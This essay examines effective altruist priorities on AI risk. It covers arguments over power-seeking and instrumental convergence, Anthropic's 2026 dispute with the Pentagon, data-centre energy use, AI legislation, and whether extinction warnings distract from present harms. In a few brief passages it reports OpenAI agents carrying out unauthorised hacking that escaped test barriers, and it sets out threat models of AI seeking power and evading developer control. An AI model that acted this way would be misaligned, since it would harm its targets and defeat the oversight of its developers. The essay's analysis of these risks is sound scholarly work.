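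Some critics think AI has already concentrated power too much. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) writes that four companies control 90% of the computing power. He also quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who complains that this is happening "in plain sight". People who share her concern would start with competition law and privacy, while people who fear a coup would first check AI systems for hidden loyalties. Limiting how much computing power one company may own could help with both concerns.

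El Louadi himself rates the concentration of power as hard to change, harder than job losses or bias, and an effective altruist would count that against working on it. 80,000 Hours still ranks its own version of the problem second, which shows that the method can account for power when the stakes are large and lasting enough. Ordinary inequality of power is not on the list, and using a calculation based on income won't change that.

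### How big is the risk from AI?

The rankings place climate change, war and inequality below AI, so they depend partly on how dangerous AI is. Estimates of that danger vary widely, partly because the argument for it has many steps. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, it must become possible to build powerful AI agents, people must have strong incentives to do so, and safe ones must be much harder to build than ones that merely look safe. Some of the unsafe systems must then seek power over people and succeed against humanity as a whole, and the result must be a catastrophe. The overall risk is 26% if each of the six steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, but 1.6% if each has a 50% chance.

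Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks the steps about safety and power. Many people who fear AI argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so AIs with all sorts of goals will seek it. Thorstad separates three claims in this argument:

1. Power would help AIs to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Many kinds of AI are therefore likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

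Only the third claim implies catastrophe, and it does not follow from the first. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Supporters of the argument reply that training can leave an AI without such scruples. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to collect keys for their own sake, and where there were many keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, whereas language models learn a great deal about what people value. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the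 research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Others have tried to prove mathematically that AIs will tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and his colleagues imagined an agent that can either shut down or move to states where it still has choices. They showed that most ways of shuffling the rewards among these states favour keeping options open. In a simplified case, there is one shutdown state and four others, and the agent goes wherever the reward is highest. If we shuffle the rewards, the highest one lands on shutdown only a fifth of the time.

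Thorstad objects by replacing the shutdown state with 96 harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only do things like count sheep. The highest reward is now in Dreamland 96 times out of 100, so by the same reasoning almost every agent would choose to count sheep forever. If that seems absurd, because a clever agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. An agent's goals come from training, which does not assign them at random.

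These objections work well against anyone who claims to have proved that AI will seek control of humanity. They do not show that the risk is low, and Thorstad doesn't offer an estimate of his own. He cautiously concludes that doubts about AI may make poverty, health and climate change relatively more attractive priorities.

His test of GPT-4o is the least convincing part, because it shows how a model answers a question, not what an agent does when it has a task to finish. In July 2026, a month after his paper, OpenAI disclosed the unauthorised hacking by its agents. In his own example, that is closer to robbing the bank than to wanting the money. Knowing that an act is wrong, as GPT-4o seemed to, evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refrain from it.

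The incident supports the step in Carlsmith's argument where some AI systems act against people's wishes in harmful ways. It also shows that the barriers developers build around their tests can fail. It does not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or would have tried to disempower humanity if they could. An agent might break into a company only to complete a task. Hacking one company also does not show that an agent could defeat every government on Earth.

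The incident should change someone's estimate more if it would be surprising in a world where AI is fairly safe. If such an incident is three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't, someone who had put the risk at 1% should raise it to about 3%, and someone at 95% should raise it to about 98%. Someone who expected accidents like this in either case should hardly change their estimate. The incident could even lower the risk if it frightens companies and governments into acting.

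El Louadi makes a broader sceptical case in a paper he finished in November 2025, which was still under review. He argues that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, or AI whose goals are both lethal and impossible to correct, in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good predicted machines that would redesign themselves ever faster. In his account, progress has been smooth and expensive, and has depended on human researchers at every stage. He classes job losses, bias and the concentration of power as observable risks, and superintelligence as a speculative one.

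One of his main pieces of evidence does not support this. He shows that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum, however fast they are improving at other things.

He is right that nobody has observed a superintelligence with hostile goals. But nobody could take precautions after the final catastrophe, so the useful evidence is whether milder versions of the problem occur. He wrote that failures were becoming much rarer and that models tended to be too eager to please, which gave little reason to expect a milder failure like the July hacking. He did concede that data up to 2025 could not rule out faster progress later.

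His rule of putting observable risks first would also weaken the case for climate policy, since most of the deaths that climate models project have not happened yet. Governments act on those projections because scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have tested their models for decades. Forecasts about AI have much weaker support, which is a good reason to trust them less but not to wait until the harm has occurred.

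Greaves and MacAskill assume that a billion dollars would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. If so, and counting only people now alive, AI safety saves more lives than the same money spent on bed nets when the risk of extinction from AI is above about 0.3%. Thorstad's arguments could therefore reasonably lower someone's estimate of that risk from 10% to 2% without changing the ranking.

The assumption about what the money achieves matters just as much. If a billion dollars would prevent only 0.1% of catastrophes, the risk would have to be above 3% for AI work to beat bed nets. Effective altruists who rank climate change lower because its funding has grown also have to apply the same reasoning to AI, where funding has grown quickly too. Coefficient expects its AI grants to triple in 2026. If funding across the whole field tripled, an extra dollar would do about a third as much good as before,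 and the original threshold would rise from 0.3% to about 0.9%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% would then do more good by funding bed nets.

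## Whether AI safety advocates oppose AI's harms selectively

AI safety advocates may be unjustifiably selective about which of AI's harms they oppose, even if AI risk deserves priority over climate change and war. Critics say they resist AI that escapes human control but tolerate AI that serves armies, employers and states.

### The danger of AI that obeys

Much AI safety research tries to make AI do what people intend, and critics ask which people. A more obedient AI will help a general who wants more targets, an employer who wants fewer staff and a police force that wants to watch a protest. Such an AI mostly threatens people who don't own it. On this view, advocates have focused on the one danger from AI that the rich and powerful share, because an AI that escaped control would threaten everyone, including its owners.

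John Horgan made this complaint briefly in Scientific American. He wrote that AI had helped rich, powerful people get richer and more powerful, but that William MacAskill "seems to worry less about human-controlled AI than about autonomous, intelligent machines". His criticism applies less to the movement now that 80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled concentration of power second, though Horgan was writing about power that people already have.

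The best-known statement of the charge is a reply to an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. The letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Three days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing (DAIR 2023). They listed the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

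They also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", arguing that it makes software seem responsible when people and companies decide to build and deploy it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted companies to document their training data and models, and to answer for what their products generate. They wanted a say for the people AI already affects, such as immigrants facing automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies have taken and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs.

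The reply by Gebru and her colleagues overstates what the letter left out. The letter asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs. It also recommended watermarking to identify synthetic media, a measure they supported. They could fairly answer that the letter treated these harms as future ones and offered nothing to the workers and artists they had in mind.

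Their own list also omits armies and the electricity that AI uses. Their 2021 paper on large language models had discussed the energy used to train them, so the omission of electricity doesn't show that they didn't care about the environment. A single document is poor evidence of what its authors are willing to tolerate, whether it is the pause letter or the reply.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) treats the dispute as a sign of a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and people most concerned about its possible future risks. Once people belong to one side, they are likely to take the other side's silence about a harm as indifference to it.

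### Ranking, silence and taking part

Critics often fail to distinguish between ranking a harm lower, saying nothing about it and taking part in it, though each needs a different defence.

Someone who ranks a harm lower should give a reason, such as its size or how many people already work on it. Critics may think the reason is bad, but it is still a stated principle. Someone who says nothing about a harm may specialise in other harms. AlgorithmWatch, for instance, takes long-term risks seriously but works on AI's present and near-future effects. A group that works only on extinction can defend its focus in the same way. Silence becomes suspicious when it serves a group's interests, as it would if the group condemned every company's military contracts except its funder's.

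Neither defence excuses taking part in a harm. A campaigner against landmines needn't say anything about cigarettes, and may think landmines are worse. But if she sells cigarettes, her work on landmines doesn't justify it. She needs a reason for selling them, perhaps that somebody else would sell more dangerous ones. People at AI companies who fear AI often give this kind of reason.

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that people who fear AI might kill us later should still demand that it not profile and exploit us now, however busy they are. This is reasonable to ask of a famous researcher, who can sign a second petition in a minute. It asks more of an organisation with a staff of ten, which would have to learn employment law before it could say anything useful about automated hiring. Schneier also observes that many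 of the researchers who warn of catastrophe are still building AI at full speed, which is a separate complaint about their own conduct.

### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows all three kinds of conduct. Its contracts are evidence of what one company run by people who fear AI is willing to sell, but not of what effective altruists or safety groups believe, so the company needs to be judged separately from them.

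The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and signed a contract worth up to $200 million that July. In September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to the summary of its later court petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In February 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to drop those two as well.

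The chief executive refused the day before the deadline. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, set out which uses the company accepted and which it did not:

| Use | Anthropic's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning, cyber operations | Already supplied | Democracies need AI to defend themselves |
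| Lawful foreign intelligence | Supported | The same |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Refused | Incompatible with democratic values, and the law has not caught up with AI |
| Partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine | Called vital | Democracies need them for defence |
| Fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement | Refused for now | Today's AI is too unreliable, and proper safeguards don't exist |

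The two refusals have different grounds. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance is moral, but it covers only Americans. His objection to fully autonomous weapons is practical and may be temporary, and he does not oppose on principle letting a machine decide to kill. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

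The Pentagon held that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, without the supplier's permission. It denied wanting mass surveillance or weapons without human supervision, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic CEO 'Cannot in Good Conscience Accede' to Pentagon's AI Demand*. Emil Michael, its technology chief, later told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development as well as those two uses, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have had the company's earlier terms in mind, since his account conflicts with both Amodei's statement and the petition.

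On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Governments had reserved that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

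In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the government's two supply chain risk designations of Anthropic. She called it "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about the dispute, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it sufficient that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory change it through updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused the government's requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

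In October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The exclusion remains in effect until the court rules.

Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business after refusing the Pentagon's terms in February, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of reports by Reuters and Al Jazeera. No court has confirmed that sum, but a company that cared only about sales would have accepted the terms.

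Anthropic has also supplied technology for war. Its technology reportedly helped in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran after the talks collapsed, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Amodei did not object. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, so that American forces would not lose it "in the middle of major combat operations".

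Anthropic has a principle that explains this pattern. It thinks democracies should have the best AI, that their armed forces should decide how to fight, and that a supplier should refuse only uses that undermine democracy or exceed what the technology can safely do. So the company isn't opposing harms selectively in the strict sense. But Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, which means it lets the government decide which wars are just. Opponents of the war in Iran can call this complicity even if Anthropic's position is consistent.

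### Safety groups and AI targeting

Safety advocates praised the refusal. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance "affronts to our dignity and liberty". In the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he urged lawmakers to write limits on both into law so that people's rights would not depend on a company's internal policy. Scott Alexander called Amodei "a precious resource that must be defended" for choosing principles over profits, according to Semafor's *Anthropic holds firm in DoD face-off over military AI* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, explained the dispute in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.

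Tegmark's position is hard to reconcile with the charge. He opposed mass surveillance, a harm that AI does while obeying people, as firmly as he opposed autonomous weapons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with no particular interest in superintelligence, came to the same conclusion about the law. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia argued in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress should protect privacy by statute instead of leaving it to companies' whims.

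In 2015, eight years before Gebru and her colleagues accused it of ignoring actual harms, the institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI researchers signed it. The United Nations and the Red Cross took up the demand in August 2026, when they called for countries to move towards binding rules. Fortune (2026) quotes their observation that the technology's own developers had "raised the alarm".

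The harder case is AI that chooses targets for people to approve. In June 2026 Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 organisations and individuals asked companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps an army takes to find a target, decide to attack it and strike. Their demand covers systems that only advise human commanders. APC's *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* names Claude among the systems that reportedly supported American and Israeli attacks on Iran, and warns that such systems make human approval a formality.

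Human approval may not be much of a safeguard when officers have little time to check an AI's targets. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 targets a day and 50 of them are wrong. A fully autonomous system would strike all 50. If officers have only seconds to check each target and catch a fifth of the mistakes, they will approve 40 wrong strikes. If they had time to catch four fifths, they would approve 10. The law might treat both cases alike, even though most of the protection comes from the time officers have to think.

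Amodei's reason for refusing autonomous weapons therefore applies to more uses than he acknowledged. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, it may also be too unreliable to suggest them to people who can't check. His best reply would be that military planners do check, and that AI might help them avoid mistakes. Outsiders can't test that claim while the evidence is secret. *Anthropic's prospectus* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, argues that the company's own stock market filing shows how limited AI safeguards and human oversight are.

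Critics of the safety groups could point out that Alexander and Tegmark praised Amodei's refusals but did not object to the uses he accepted, even though the statement they were responding to listed operational planning among Claude's uses. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) also did not criticise Anthropic's other military work. It criticised the Pentagon for rejecting Anthropic's limits, reported that a January memo had apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch is not known for longtermism, so the same omission by the safety groups is weak evidence that longtermism explains their silence.

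The charge therefore fails against the best-known group that critics accuse when it concerns autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but it has more force on AI-assisted targeting. Tegmark's principle is that AI should never kill people "without meaningful human control", and if 40 wrong strikes get through, the control isn't meaningful. Advocates who hold that principle have as much reason to oppose hurried approval as to oppose weapons that need no approval. Those who care only about extinction hold a narrower principle, which does explain their silence, because helping an army bomb a city doesn't bring an AI closer to escaping human control. They would still have reason to worry if armies came to rely on AI so heavily that nobody could switch it off.

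### Electricity and data centres

Critics also accuse AI safety advocates of ignoring AI's effect on the climate. In 2023 Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, complained that talk of extinction distracted from harms such as "fueling climate collapse with resource consumption", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, a little under 3%. These figures include the data centres behind email, video and online shopping, but AI accounts for much of the expected growth.

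Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruist group in Washington, wrote the best-known reply to people who feel guilty about using AI. He argued in a series of essays in 2025 that one person's use of a chatbot has almost no effect on the environment. Epoch AI had estimated that a typical ChatGPT prompt used about 0.3 watt-hours. At that rate, 100 prompts a day would use about 11 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 0.1% of the nearly 11,000 that an average American home uses. Masley thinks people who care about the climate should worry about heating, driving and flying instead.

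His arithmetic is correct for short text prompts. An AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more electricity, so his figure will become less useful as people give AI longer tasks.

Prompts of this kind use little electricity even when added together. OpenAI said in 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.3 watt-hours each, that comes to about 0.27 terawatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of what data centres used in 2024. Most of the electricity must therefore go on other things, including training new models, generating video and running ordinary software. A critic worried about the total should look at what companies are building, which individual users can do little about.

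Masley's argument is about individuals and does not address this concern. The International Energy Agency expected data centres to cause nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030. If utilities meet that demand by building gas plants or keeping coal plants open, emissions will rise even though each prompt uses very little electricity. The rise could still be small compared with emissions from transport or steel, so an effective altruist can reasonably rank data centres low among climate problems. That ranking would change if the projections are much too low.

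Worldwide totals also hide local harm. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI powered a huge data centre with gas turbines near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had polluted air. Campaigners counted as many as 35 turbines, which the company had been running without air permits. The county later permitted 15. The turbines add almost nothing to the world's emissions, but people nearby breathe the fumes. A net count of deaths from climate change can hide local harm in the same way.

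Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and launched xAI the same year. He is a clear example of someone who warned about AI and then took part in its harms, though it would be unfair to blame the thousands of other signatories for what he did. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on data centres in the United States. It says it builds AI because careful companies should stay at the front of the field, and that reason also has to justify the electricity its data centres use.

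It would be odd to accuse advocates of a halt to AI development of tolerating the harms of data centres, because their main proposal would reduce them. If governments banned ever larger training runs, as Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes, companies would have less reason to build data centres, and electricity use would probably grow more slowly. Yudkowsky wants the ban for another reason, but people who live near a planned data centre would still benefit.

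A stated principle therefore explains why most effective altruists say little about data centres, since the effect on the climate is small compared with other sources of emissions and other people already work on it. The principle justifies silence about a case like Memphis, where the harm is unfair as well as local, only if one accepts that total harm is all that matters. Critics who reject that view disagree with effective altruists about ethics, but they haven't shown a double standard.

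### Jobs, discrimination and the law

The bills that advocates back are good evidence of which harms they oppose, because backing a bill takes time and makes enemies. The main AI safety law of 2025 was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September after vetoing the stricter SB 1047 the year before. SB 53's sponsors included two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December.

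SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employee whistleblowers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion worth of property in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack that AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control.

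SB 53 covers some harm that people do with AI as well as harm from AI that escapes human control. But it leaves out almost everything on Gebru and Bender's list. A developer would have nothing to report under the law if its AI hiring tool wrongly rejected 100,000 women, nor would a company that used AI to replace half its staff.

California's legislators also passed SB 7 that year, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems to make decisions about them, and barred them from relying on software alone to discipline or fire people. The California Labor Federation sponsored the bill, and none of the groups behind SB 53 did. Newsom vetoed it in October. Unions and safety groups each worked on the bill closest to their own concern, which looks more like specialisation than hostility.

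In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban would have blocked both safety laws like SB 53 and laws against discrimination, such as a Colorado law on AI in hiring, lending and housing. Two AI safety groups, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, campaigned against the ban alongside civil rights groups and unions, and Amodei opposed it in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Safety groups had their own reasons to oppose it, so this doesn't prove they cared about discrimination. But if they had been content to let employers use AI however they liked, they could have asked for an exemption for safety laws alone.

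The AI safety group Encode worked on algorithmic bias before it took up catastrophic risk. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk. She feared that the algorithms would be biased against Black and Hispanic defendants.

AI safety advocates have said more about AI eventually making human work obsolete than about the jobs people are losing to it now. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* shows that the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence listed "human economic obsolescence" and losses of freedom and civil liberties before extinction. Economic obsolescence refers to a future in which hardly anyone's work is worth paying for, but people who have just lost a job to existing software need retraining, redundancy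 pay or a new employer. By March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the technology institute of America's largest union federation, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union. Signing a declaration takes much less money and time than campaigning for a bill, so the alliance will mean more to unions if safety groups also campaign for something like SB 7.

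The people who sell AI to employers have more to explain. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, and his company, Anthropic, sells software that does such work. He has asked governments to prepare, and he thinks the technology is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it. That reasoning would excuse almost any business whose competitors are willing to do the same, so it is convincing only if Anthropic does something for workers that those competitors would not.

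Safety groups that don't sell anything follow a principle that explains most of their record on jobs and discrimination. They work on harm that could be enormous and irreversible, and leave to others the harm that courts, unions and later laws can still put right. But a woman whom a biased hiring program rejects may never learn why, so she has little chance of getting a remedy. She could fairly ask safety groups to support a law requiring employers to tell her, since these groups already want AI companies to be open about much larger dangers.

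## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

A safety group could support a law on automated hiring and still make it less likely to pass, if the group's warnings about extinction used up legislators' attention to AI. Many critics think something like this has happened. In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered them in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argued that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously, and that anyone who governs AI must deal with both kinds of risk. His argument shows that extinction deserves some attention but doesn't establish how much, and Price granted that time and money are finite.

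Warnings of extinction could draw public concern, news coverage, research money or legislation away from present harms, and evidence about one of these doesn't show what happens to the others. A person can worry more about everything at once, but a foundation has a limited budget and a parliament can pass only so many laws in a year.

### The distraction argument

Critics have mostly made the argument in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned it into premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

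1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they call for self-regulation.
3. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws for AI that may exist one day.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows.

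Swoboda and colleagues mainly reject the first premise. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives were powerful before warnings about AI got much attention, and tobacco and energy companies dominated debates about their industries by playing down the risks. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

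They also doubt the second premise, because people who start worrying about one danger of AI may go on to worry about others. But they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone concerned about bias may want companies to clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and so has a stake in the answer.

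The point about causes is a good one, but the argument they reconstruct requires more than a critic needs, since any one of the four effects could do harm. Swoboda and colleagues also cite signs that interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Imagine that legislators spent 100 hours on AI in 2022, 80 of them on present harms, and 400 hours in 2024, 200 of them on present harms. If the warnings brought in the extra hours, they increased the time spent on present harms. If ChatGPT would have brought in the same hours anyway, and present harms would have kept their 80% share, the warnings reduced that time by 120 hours.

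### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on public concern, with 10,800 participants in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

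The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved these ratings. "Immediate harms" include bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
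| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, about three would pass that test by luck, so they adjusted their p-values upwards.

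Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. They did not reliably make people care less about immediate harms, and in the first study they also made people think AI more capable of causing those harms. The only result that suggests distraction comes from the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study found a slight rise, and its figures imply a true effect between −0.2 and +0.4. The average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be hard to notice in practice.

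*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems, according to the University of Zurich, where she and Gilardi work.

Her caution is right, because the participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey, so the results can't show the effects of years of warnings. Ratings also don't require trade-offs. Someone can give ten out of ten to both extinction and biased hiring, but a committee with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, but their published test of distraction uses ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see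 AI as humanlike, accepts the finding about individuals and notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that jobs, relationships and mental health are better subjects for raising concern. If they are right, extinction competes weakly for the public's attention, and the groups that campaign on it may be wasting mainly their own effort.

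### News coverage

Extinction also makes up a small share of news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half mentioned harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third mentioned legal and rights problems, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the articles.

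Only 1.9% of articles mentioned environmental harm, which supports critics who think journalists neglect AI's use of energy and water. Right-wing outlets mentioned extinction most often (9.1% of their articles, against 6.8% on the left) and the environment least (0.7% against 2.4%). This could mean that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of the environment, or that right-wing editors were less interested in the environment to begin with.

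The percentages are rough. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading about three quarters of the articles they found, and the AI model that sorted the harms put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories. The results also depend on how the categories are defined. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries by the same researchers, found that a fifth of American articles dealt with failures of AI safety, but that category includes both unreliable chatbots and human extinction.

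Counting articles also ignores their prominence. A front-page warning from a famous scientist counts the same as a paragraph about privacy on an inside page, and a total for almost three years could hide a few months in 2023 when extinction led the news. Still, these figures make it hard to believe that extinction has driven coverage of jobs or discrimination out of the papers.

### Research money

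Critics have a stronger case about money. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch complain that longtermism and effective altruism "receive outsized resources". They cite $336 million from Coefficient Giving for AI safety research, OpenAI's grants for work on superhuman AI, and a British alignment fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. They fear that this leaves fewer resources for nearer dangers, such as chatbots that manipulate people's emotions.

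*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out the same grievance more fully. Researchers who study bias and inequality see the safety side as better organised, better at recruiting students and better at getting sympathisers into influential jobs. Some struggled for years to attract funding. Others suffered professionally for raising problems at companies that now invest in work on catastrophic risk, or at least pay lip service to it. Bristow and colleagues add that people on the safety side dispute the imbalance, which the paper does not try to measure.

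AI safety seems to receive more money than work on AI's present harms. Coefficient gives AI safety hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while the grants that sustain an organisation like Timnit Gebru's institute are around a million dollars each. But this gap doesn't show that one field took money from the other. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, so the foundation's yearly support rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 after warnings of extinction had become famous. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerns AI's present effects.

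What donors would otherwise have paid for also matters. If Coefficient stopped funding AI safety, it would more likely turn to bed nets or pandemic prevention than to research on biased algorithms. Government money is different, because the ministry that pays for alignment research could easily have paid for a study of how AI decides who gets welfare benefits.

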